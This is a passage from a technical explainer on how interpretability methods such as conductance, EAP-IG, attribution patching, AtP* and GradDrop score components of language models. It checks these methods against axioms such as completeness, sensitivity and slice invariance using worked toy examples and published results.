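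With n steps, the discrete scores in this example sum to 1 + 1/n, which is 1.2 for five steps and 1.01 for a hundred. The sum exceeds 1 because the formula takes the gradient at the end of each step, where it is largest. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step gives exactly 1 for any n, because the metric is a product of two units.

### Four procedures under one name

The scores for the same example under four procedures are:

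| Procedure | What moves | What multiplies the gradient | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | The unit's own movement at each step | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line in activation space | Both units together | Clean minus corrupted activation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | The input | Clean minus corrupted activation | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| One component alone, in the clean run | One unit | Clean minus corrupted activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

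Integrating along the straight line in activation space is ordinary integrated gradients applied to the upper part of the network. The experimenter overwrites the whole layer with h(x′) + α(h(x) − h(x′)), so in the example the path is (α, α) and each gradient averages ½ along it. Like conductance, this method is complete on a cut, but its path goes through activations that the lower part of the network cannot produce. When h₁ is ½, the network always computes h₂ = ¼, but the straight line sets h₂ to ½. The method also needs a separate set of passes for each layer.

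**EAP-IG.** Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching for edges. The score of an edge from node u to node v is the difference in u's output between the two runs, times the gradient with respect to v's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points:

score of (u, v) = (z_u − z_u′) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂z_v, with the gradient at x⁽ᵏ⁾

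Here z_u and z_u′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, and z_v is the input of v. (The published formula has corrupted minus clean, and a loss equal to −m, so the signs cancel.)

The original notation is easy to misread, because z stands for the token embeddings when it has no subscript and for a node's activation when it has one. The interpolation is between embeddings, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) instead defines the path in the edge's own activation, and *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a line between activations.

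EAP-IG takes its gradients from the same path as conductance but multiplies their average by the difference between the endpoints, so its scores need not sum to the total effect. For any component, conductance minus the EAP-IG score equals the covariance along the path between the gradient and the rate at which the component changes. The covariance is zero for h₁, which changes at a constant rate. For h₂, the gradient α and the rate 2α rise together, and their covariance is 1/6, the amount missing from the sum.

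The averaged gradient on its own is an older score called internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with conductance and objected that it can have the wrong sign. If a unit computes −x and the metric is the unit's value, raising x lowers the metric, but the gradient with respect to the unit is +1. EAP-IG corrects the sign by multiplying the averaged gradient by the change in activation, which is −1 when x rises by 1, but this does not make EAP-IG complete.

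Making EAP-IG's scores complete would take almost no extra work. An EAP-IG run already computes the activations at every interpolated input except the corrupted one, and the corrupted run provides those. Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation over its own step, before summing, would turn the node scores into conductance and make the scores of edges on a cut sum to the total effect, up to discretisation error.

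When there are few steps, a sum close to the total effect is weak evidence of completeness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses five steps, at x = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the example, this gives EAP-IG scores of 0.44 and 0.60, which sum to 1.04. This is close to the total effect because the error from using only five points offsets the error in the formula. With more steps, the sum falls towards 5/6.

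The purpose of EAP-IG was to rank edges so that the top ones form a faithful circuit, not to achieve completeness, and it ranks them well in several tasks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also tests a simpler score that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients, and it does nearly as well. This score is the average of the noising and denoising versions of attribution patching. It gives ½ and ½ in this example but is not complete in general.

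**One component alone.** Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, write integrated gradients as the interpolation of a single edge while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. For a component c, let t run from 0 to 1 and set its activation to c(x′) + t(c(x) − c(x′)). The rate at which the metric changes is then (c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂m/∂c, and integrating this rate gives the total change:

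∫₀¹ (c(x) − c(x′)) · ∂m/∂c dt = m(x) − m(x | c ← c(x′))

The right-hand side is the noising effect of c. With enough steps, this procedure gives the same scores as activation patching, so its scores fail to add up in the same cases. In the example, both scores are 1. If we interpolate in the corrupted run instead, we get the denoising effects, which are both 0.

Integrated gradients at a hidden layer takes several forward and backward passes per component to approximate a number that activation patching computes exactly with one forward pass, so there seems to be little reason to run it on a large scale. Venhoff and colleagues themselves use the average of the clean and corrupted gradients in their experiments.

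### Which features move together

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use integrated gradients to score learned features. They obtain these from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. If a is the activation, then

a = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They score the features and the error term ε alike.

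The formula interpolates a node's own activation, using ten evenly spaced points that include the corrupted value but not the clean one. As printed, it sums the ten gradients without dividing by ten, so every score would be about ten times too large. This would not affect the ranking, but it would affect which scores pass a fixed threshold.

Applied to one feature at a time, the formula is the one-component procedure and approximates the exact patch effect, which Marks and colleagues want to estimate. But they say that the effects of features that do not depend on each other can be calculated in parallel, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, not with the number of features. This scaling is possible only if many features change in the same pass. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also describes the method as treating one sublayer at a time,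 such as the attention heads of a layer, an MLP, or a point in the residual stream. In practice, then, the method follows a straight line in activation space, restricted to one sublayer.

Moving the features together changes what the scores estimate. Features in one sublayer are not inputs to each other, but they can still interact later in the network, as h₁ and h₂ do. Moving these two units separately gives scores of 1 and 1, the exact patch effects, while moving them together gives ½ and ½. The two procedures agree if the features do not interact.

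In exchange, the joint version's scores for all the features and the error term in a sublayer sum to the effect of patching the whole sublayer, apart from discretisation error. This is because the activation a is linear in the features and the error term, so a moves in a straight line when they all move at a constant rate, and the gradient with respect to fᵢ is the gradient with respect to a, dotted with vᵢ. The sum is the total effect for the residual stream at all positions, which is a cut, but only the effect of patching the MLP when the sublayer is a single MLP. In either case, the scores no longer sum to the patching effect if the error term is left out.

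AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits, implements another variant. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, it interpolates all nodes at once, mixing each node's current output with its corrupted output. A late node's inputs are already partly corrupted, and the mixing corrupts its output further. In a chain of copying nodes with a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of 0, the first node has the value α, the second α², and the tenth α¹⁰. Late nodes therefore stay close to their corrupted values for most of the interpolation.

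### Do the axioms pick one of them?

Conductance and integrating gradients along the straight line in activation space both satisfy completeness, so completeness alone is not enough to choose between them. The uniqueness claim from 2017 doesn't help either, because it is false as stated, but the reason it is false also matters at hidden layers.

The part of the claim about path methods rests on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about sharing costs. Several customers each demand some quantity of a good, F is the cost of meeting all the demands, and each customer has to pay a share. *A Rigorous Study* lists what the theorem assumes:

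- No demand means no cost, so F is zero at the baseline, which is itself zero.
- F has continuous first derivatives.
- More demand never lowers the cost, so F is non-decreasing in every variable.
- No customer pays a negative share.

Under these conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, along which no variable reverses direction. The last two assumptions are natural for bills but not for neural networks, where attention heads such as 10.7 and 11.10 should have negative scores.

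Without those assumptions, the conclusion is false. *A Rigorous Study* gives a counterexample with F = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). Moving across adds 1 to the score of x₁, because x₂ is 1. Moving down adds −1 to the score of x₂, because x₁ is 1. The scores sum to the total effect of 0. The method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, as any fixed path does. But F never decreases when either variable grows, so no monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), or average of such paths, could give a negative score.

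Paths that turn back can produce almost any scores. For the same F with an input of (1, 1), the straight line gives ½ and ½. If the path first goes clockwise around the unit square n times, the scores become ½ + n and ½ − n. With n = 100, they are 100.5 and −99.5, and all of these axioms still hold.

*A Rigorous Study* repairs the theorem by adding non-decreasing positivity, the axiom about negative scores that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also use. The proof first shifts and reflects the variables so that the baseline is zero and the input is positive. It then adds a linear function steep enough to make F non-decreasing, which is possible because the slopes of F are bounded. Friedman's theorem now applies to both the sum and the linear function, and linearity means that subtracting the second result from the first gives the result for F. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are again averages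 over monotone paths. The paper left open a conjecture that the original axioms alone limit the methods to averages over paths of some kind.

The repaired theorem doesn't single out conductance either, because the path through a hidden layer need not be monotone. Suppose h₁ = x and h₂ = 4x(1 − x), and the metric is still h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₂ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the hidden layer moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) along an arch. The endpoints are the same as in the counterexample, but here a straight line at the input produces the detour. The conductances are 2/3 for h₁ and −2/3 for h₂. The negative score violates non-decreasing positivity, since the metric never decreases in either unit. It is also odd because h₂ has the same value in both runs, so patching it does nothing. The straight line in activation space gives zero to both units.

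*A Rigorous Study* notes that conductance may follow a non-monotone path, and takes this as a sign that such paths are useful. That is reasonable if the aim is to follow what happens inside the network as the input changes gradually, but less so if the aim is to explain the difference between two particular runs, since h₂ is the same in both.

Even when the path is monotone, the theorem allows many different attributions. In the example with h₂ = x², changing h₁ before h₂ gives scores of 0 and 1, the opposite order gives 1 and 0, and other monotone paths give every split in between. The theorem also assumes that a method depends only on the two endpoints and the function above the hidden layer, but conductance also depends on the lower part of the network. Replacing h₂ = x² with h₂ = x leaves the endpoints and the metric unchanged, but changes the conductances from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and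 1/2.

If any of these results selects a method at a hidden layer, it selects integrated gradients along the straight line in activation space. The axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to single out the straight line among monotone paths would apply there with activations as the variables, though the result would still depend on the choice of coordinates. This method can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along a crease where the gradient does not exist. If the inputs to max are instead hidden units h₁ = x and h₂ = x², conductance avoids the crease and gives them 1 and 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance "mathematically natural" and defend it by experiment, without claiming that it is unique.

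### Paths that adapt to the model

A path can also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues designed EAP-GP to avoid regions where the gradient is close to zero, which they think a straight line crosses too often. The path starts at a node's clean activation. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. The score is the endpoint difference times the average gradient along the path. They report that EAP-GP finds more faithful circuits than EAP-IG.

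The published formulas do not define a path method, however. Every step has length 1, regardless of the distance between the two activations or the number of steps, so the path may not reach the corrupted activation. Even a path that matches the corrupted output may end at a different activation, since different activations can produce the same output. As in EAP-IG, the average also weights all gradients equally instead of multiplying each by its own step.

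Correcting this would remove most of the reason for choosing a special path. If only one edge's activation changes, the integral of the gradient along any path between the same endpoints equals the change in the metric. A straight line and an adaptive path would both give the exact patch effect, and could differ only in how many steps a good approximation requires.

The choice of path affects the scores when several components move together. An adaptive path through a whole layer would still satisfy completeness and dummy if it ended in the right place, but whether it satisfied linearity would depend on how it adapts. EAP-GP's path follows the model's whole output, so the same path can serve every metric computed from that output. If the path followed the metric instead, the "Mary" logit, the "John" logit and their difference could each have a different path, and head 9.9's score for the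 logit difference might not equal its "Mary" score minus its "John" score.

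## Sensitivity and components that matter but score zero

A list of scores can have the right sum and still give zero to a component that the behaviour depends on. Sensitivity is the axiom that forbids this. For one component c, with the rest of the run left as it is and later layers free to respond, it requires that

if m(x | c ← c(x′)) ≠ m(x), then the score of c is not zero

This is the noising version, and there is a matching denoising version. Noising activation patching satisfies the first by definition, and denoising activation patching satisfies the second, because the score is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Attribution patching satisfies neither, because its formula uses the metric's slope at one end of the patch and does not use the metric's value at the other end.

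### Saturation and overshoot

Let the metric depend on a single unit y. Attribution patching can then go wrong in several ways:

| Metric | Clean y | Corrupted y | Noising effect | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(y, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(y − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 max(y − 1, 0) − y | 1.1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| (y − 1)² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, the unit is saturated because the metric rises with y only until y reaches 1, then stays flat. Noising lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at y = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. With the gradient from the corrupted run, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example to criticise gradient times activation, though they print max(y, 1) where the argument needs min(y, 1). The printed function has a slope of 1 at y = 2. Integrating the gradient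 from 0 to 2 gives the correct score of 1, because the path includes the part where the metric rises.

In the second row, attribution patching overestimates the effect. The metric is flat until y reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Attribution patching applies that slope to the whole distance of 1.1, although the metric rises only over the last 0.1, so the estimate is eleven times too large. This error requires an input just above the threshold. Dhamdhere and colleagues put theirs just below it, where the slope and the estimate are both 0. In the third row, a small change to the metric gives the estimate the wrong sign.

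Both forms of patching satisfy the dummy axiom. If the metric does not depend on a component, replacing its activation changes nothing and the slope is zero everywhere. But the axiom does not rule out the overshoot, because it does not limit the score of a unit that affects the metric at some values, and the metric depends on y above 1. The axiom even allows the last row, where the patch has no effect and the estimate is 4, because y = 1 would change the metric.

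Overestimating a component's effect usually does less harm than underestimating it. Researchers usually patch the highest-scoring components as a check, which reveals any score that is too high. A saturated unit ranks at the bottom of the list, so nobody patches it. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on false negatives, which are components with a large patch effect but a small estimate. Most language models use smooth functions, whose slopes are seldom exactly zero, so a typical false negative has a score that is far too small but not zero, and does not strictly violate sensitivity.

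### Two causes of false negatives, and their repairs

Attention is a common source of saturation. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If only one key varies, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. Suppose the score is 6 in the clean run and would be −2 after the patch. The weight would fall by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. Attribution patching multiplies the sigmoid's slope at 6, about 0.0025, by the score's drop of 8. This gives an estimated fall of 0.02, which is too small by a factor of 44.

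Kramár and colleagues repair this by computing the softmax step exactly. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, which gives the attention weights that the patch would really produce. They then multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights:

estimated effect of the query = (clean weights − patched weights) · ∂m/∂(weights)

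Everything after the softmax remains a linear approximation. Keys are harder to handle because each key affects the attention of all later positions, and the obvious method takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues give a version that takes quadratic time. Handling all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the patch effect is 0.10. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but estimates the indirect effect as −0.999, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, which is a hundred times too small.

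GradDrop addresses this problem by setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero at a time and computing attribution patching scores for every component each time. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.001. The result is 1.01 / 11, or about 0.09. It is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks last. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if some intermediate results are reused.

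The tradeoff is that GradDrop violates the dummy axiom. Let the output be a + b, where a later layer computes b = −a. The output is 0 whatever a is, so a is a dummy, and both its patch effect and its gradient are 0. Dropping the later layer's contribution to the gradient leaves a gradient of 1, so a gets a positive score.

Kramár and colleagues tested the combined method, AtP*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair changes "City: Barcelona, Country:" to "City: Beijing, Country:", another is a version of the name task, and a third is two unrelated passages of text. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components, while GradDrop corrected the worst false negatives among neurons. Of the three neurons the paper highlights, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects,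 as expected if effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues measure success by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the top components, and they present the results as curves instead of a single number. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because different effects cancel on different prompts. For a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax repair. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

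*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that its reimplementation of GradDrop on Pythia-410M reduced relative error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. This may not be a fair test, because the paper describes GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which is a different procedure, and lists it as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching.

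Neither repair guarantees sensitivity, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to check for effects that the scores still miss. They patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect. The test assumes that effects within a subset roughly add up.

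### Curvature as a warning

*When Attribution Patching Lies* approaches the error more generally, through the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let δ be the change that the patch makes to an activation, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. Then

patch effect = first-order estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where both effects are the change in the metric (patched minus unpatched). The reliability score compares the first omitted term with the estimate:

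R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

The omitted term is relatively small when R is much less than 1, but when R is near 1, curvature could change the size or sign of the score. Differentiating the product of the gradient and δ gives Hδ directly with one more backward pass, so computing R does not require the whole matrix H, which would be enormous. The proposed correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate.

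In the attention example, with the weight itself as the metric, R is about 4, which is a clear warning. The correction raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.10, still far below the true 0.88, because the curvature at s = 6 is a poor guide to the steep part of the sigmoid. A multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is 0.92. For min(y, 1), slope and curvature are both 0 at y = 2, so a single correction leaves the score at 0. The published procedure still flags the unit, because it treats R as infinite whenever the estimate is 0.

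The experiments used the name task, factual completion, and a task in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The error below is the average error on the five heads with the largest patch effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
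| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The factual results are harder to explain. Integrating the gradient along one head's own path should recover its patch effect exactly, but with ten steps the error on Gemma-2-2B was still 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. When two good approximations agree with each other but not with the reference, the remaining error may come from a mismatch between the quantities being compared rather than from curvature.

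Such an error can push an important head far down a ranking. In GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 ranks seventh by patch effect on the name task, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would omit it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th.

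The reliability score is useful but imprecise as a general check for inaccurate estimates. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when the quarter of components with the smallest effects were excluded.

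*When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to how the network responds downstream rather than to the nonlinearity at the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. These results are good evidence against using local curvature for neurons, but weaker evidence against the softmax repair, which recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses no local second derivative.

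The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on where a neuron is measured. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same effect, but in Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 35.2% when the neuron was measured before the function and 4.3% when it was measured after. Measuring after the function removes one nonlinear step with no drawback, and Kramár and colleagues already do this.

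To scale the correction to large models without a separate calculation for every head, *When Attribution Patching Lies* computes one product Hδ for all components together and reads off each component's part. That part also includes interactions with other components, which can make the correction wrong. For the AND gate ab, plain attribution patching already gives the correct noising effects of 1 and 1, so the correction should be 0. The shared calculation instead lowers both scores to ½. These scores happen to add up to the total effect, but they no longer estimate patch effects.

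### A few components carry most of the error

Patching some components directly is another way to find errors, without derivatives. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues patch a small number of components and use the errors they find to correct the others. This can work because the errors have a pattern. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts, and the components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have them on another. Errors on the same prompt also often have the same sign. In 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer had errors of the same sign.

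For a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements in a layer, which has 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. It measures 64 neurons spread evenly from the lowest to the highest estimates and 192 with the largest estimates. It adds the median error among the 64 to the estimate of every neuron it has not measured. Compared with measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same running time, this reduced the mean absolute error by 17% on the name task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

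The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead, the shift made the scores worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on the name task in Gemma. The errors in large estimates evidently differ from those in typical ones.

A common shift also conflicts with the dummy axiom. A neuron with no influence on the metric has a correct estimate of exactly 0, but the method moves it to the median error. The shift is small and lowers the average error, but readers could no longer use zero scores to identify irrelevant neurons. Leaving exact zeros unchanged would avoid the problem for neurons whose activation is the same in both runs.

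The method can fit a separate correction for each component over many prompts. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, calibrating on 50 prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without any patching on the 100 test prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is selection, because the calibration measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was largest. A head that saturates only when its estimate is small would seldom enter such a sample.

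### Components that have spares

All of these repairs target the patch effect, so none can help when that effect is zero. In an OR gate with both units on, noising either one alone doesn't change the output, so a score of zero satisfies sensitivity. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score if changing a component alone affects the output in this run, while dummy requires a zero score if the component never affects the output. A unit with a working backup meets neither condition because it affects the output only when the backup is off, so neither axiom determines its score.

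Language models contain many approximate cases. In what researchers call self-repair, later components change their behaviour to make up for one that an experimenter has removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the name task in GPT-2 Small as the first known example. It measures the repair by removing the three name movers and comparing every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. Heads whose contribution rises are doing the repairing. Self-repair can hide large effects, as the co-ablation results for this task showed.

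The effect occurs in more than one circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall and found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so favours networks with backup components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a chosen task. Self-repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the lost contribution. A head with a large direct contribution can therefore have a positive, negative or near-zero patch effect, depending on the prompt.

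Some self-repair involves no spare component. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the final LayerNorm. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), where the first number favours the right answer, and a head contributes 1 of the 3. With a simplified LayerNorm that divides by length, the first number becomes 0.95 with the head and 0.89 without it, a patch effect of 0.05. With a fixed divisor, the effect would have been 0.32. The normalisation therefore hides five sixths of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda also identify anti-erasure, in which a small number of neurons that normally counteract what a head writes do so less when the head is missing.

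One response is to measure each component's direct contribution, which later compensation cannot mask. This method misses components that affect the output only through other components. Kramár and colleagues also expect GradDrop to recover some masked components, because one of its terms leaves out the compensating layer.

Kramár and colleagues' subset test can also detect redundancy, although they designed it for another purpose. If each subset includes every component independently with probability p, noising unit a of the OR gate has an effect only when b is also in the subset. The difference between subsets with and without a therefore averages p, whereas patching a alone gives 0. They treat this difference as a bias because they want the effect of a alone, and they can keep the bias small by choosing a small p. A larger p makes redundant components easier to detect.

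## Implementation invariance when the implementation is what is studied

We can check completeness and sensitivity within one network, but implementation invariance compares two networks that compute the same function. The comparison is simple for pixels, because both networks take the same pixels as input. For heads and neurons, the axiom depends on what we require the two networks to share. They might share only the function from prompts to outputs, or also the component and its effect on the output, or everything except the coordinates in which we write an activation.

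### Two networks with one function

A network can compute f(x) = x directly, or as x + 5x − 5x. Let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Both forms of patching give the input a score of 1 in either network. The longer network also has two hidden units, 5x and −5x, with patch effects of 5 and −5. The direct network has no corresponding units, so the axiom can't be applied to these two scores.

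Two networks with the same list of components can be compared, but then the axiom is far too strong. Swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the model computes, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Implementation invariance therefore requires position 9.9 to keep its score, although a different head is now there. But a score that depends on what a head does must move with the head. Both requirements can be met only if the two heads have equal scores. By the same argument, all twelve heads in the layer must have equal scores, and so must all the neurons in an MLP.

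The original reasons for the axiom do not apply here. Sundararajan and colleagues informally describe attribution as assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features, and point out that this does not refer to implementation details. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, the scores may carry information about the architecture. But someone who patches head 9.9 wants to know how these particular weights produce the answer, so the score is useful only if it carries such information. Even if the cancelling units in x + 5x − 5x are an accident of training, anyone who wants to prune or edit the network needs to know about them.

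*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that do modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a number p, as hours do at 12. Both answer every question correctly and with identical confidence. One stores a separate list of p logits for each pair of numbers, so changing a list affects only one question. The other stores a single list and shifts it by the sum of the two numbers, so changing that list affects every question. The paper measures this difference by counting the independent small changes to the predictions that each mechanism allows. Each list allows p − 1 changes, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The system with p² separate lists therefore allows p²(p − 1) changes, while the system with one shared list allows p − 1. For p = 5, these counts are 100 and 4.

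Even this count depends on what the experimenter is allowed to change. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Changing the shared weights gives a different count from changing each position's copy separately, even though the starting network is the same.

Networks with different weights can still share a mechanism, however. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can fit many circuits. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the circuits that implement them are approximately equivalent. Interpretations range from those that fit only one circuit to those that fit any circuit and give no information about the computation. Implementation invariance over whole networks is close to the second extreme,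 since it keeps the function and discards how the network computes it.

### The same component in two networks

A more useful axiom keeps more fixed than the function. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) defines a version of implementation invariance for input features that influence one another, in which the causal graph and the relations between features stay fixed and only the model varies. Changing the graph is supposed to change the attributions.

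For hidden units, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, worked out what to hold fixed. They call a division of the network into a lower part h and an upper part g a slice. Two slices are equivalent with respect to a unit c if they meet two conditions:

- c has the same activation on every input.
- On every input, setting c to any value v gives the same output.

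In patching notation, two slices are equivalent if c(x) and m(x | c ← v) are the same in both. Everything else may differ, including the other units and how the upper part computes its output. The axiom of slice invariance requires an attribution method to give c the same score in equivalent slices.

For example, two networks could both compute u = 5x, with one outputting x + u − 5x and the other u − 4x. If an experimenter sets u to v, both output v − 4x, so u must have the same score in both.

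Activation patching satisfies slice invariance by definition, because its scores depend only on the outputs before and after a replacement, which are the same for equivalent slices. Attribution patching satisfies it too, because the gradient is the slope of m(x | c ← v) at v = c(x), and equal functions have equal slopes. Both methods give u a score of 5 in either network.

Slice invariance also distinguishes two kinds of integrated gradients. In the earlier example, h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and the metric is h₁h₂. Moving the squaring to the upper part gives h₂ = x and the metric h₁h₂². The slices with respect to h₁ are equivalent, since setting h₁ to v gives vx² in both.

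| Score of h₁ | Squaring below the layer | Squaring above the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Straight line in activation space | 1/2 | 1/3 |

For conductance, the gradient at h₁ is α² in both versions. The straight line in activation space sets h₂ to α in both versions, so the gradient is α in one and α² in the other. Conductance satisfies the axiom as long as the slices also agree on the interpolated inputs. Slice invariance is therefore a reason to prefer conductance, while the theorems about monotone paths are a reason to prefer the straight line.

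Leino and colleagues add a second axiom, preprocessing, which connects hidden units to inputs. If one input is perfectly predictable from the others, we can remove it and have an internal unit compute it instead. The axiom requires that unit to have the same influence the input had.

They state that only one measure satisfies slice invariance and preprocessing:

influence of c = average of ∂m/∂c over a chosen distribution of inputs

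This is the internal influence score that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised. The proof takes a unit c in any slice and builds a new slice that passes on all the original inputs together with c. The upper part of the new slice computes the other units from the inputs. The two slices are equivalent with respect to c, so slice invariance gives c the same influence in both. In the new slice, c acts as an extra input that the others predict perfectly, so preprocessing lets the proof treat the influence of a hidden unit as the influence of an input.

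Three further axioms answer that question:

- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the influence of an input is its coefficient.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same derivative with respect to an input throughout the distribution, the input has the same influence in both.
- Distribution linearity: the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences.

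At a single point, a function has the same derivative as some linear function, so marginality and linear agreement imply that its influence there equals that derivative. Distribution linearity extends this result to averages.

The uniqueness depends on these input axioms, even though the theorem lists only slice invariance and preprocessing. A method that assigns every unit zero attribution also satisfies those two. So does activation patching, because overwriting a predictable input with its corrupted value gives the same output as overwriting a unit that computes it.

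Linear agreement rules out both activation patching and attribution patching, since in a linear model they give the coefficient times the change in activation. If we amend the axiom to allow this, and use a distribution that contains only the clean prompt, the same proof leads to attribution patching. Marginality still rules out activation patching. For example, the functions min(y, 1) and the constant 1 both have a slope of 0 at y = 2, so marginality requires y to get the same score in both, but noising y to 0 lowers only the first. Leino and colleagues want the restriction because a network's behaviour is unpredictable away from the inputs it normally gets. The drawback is that the score misses saturated units.

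### Rules that replace the gradient

Both forms of patching satisfy slice invariance because they treat the upper part of the network as a function. Some other methods also use its internal structure.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017, replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with a ratio. In its simplest form, this is the change in the nonlinearity's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what goes into it. Sundararajan and colleagues test the method on two networks, where ReLU(x) means max(x, 0):

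f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

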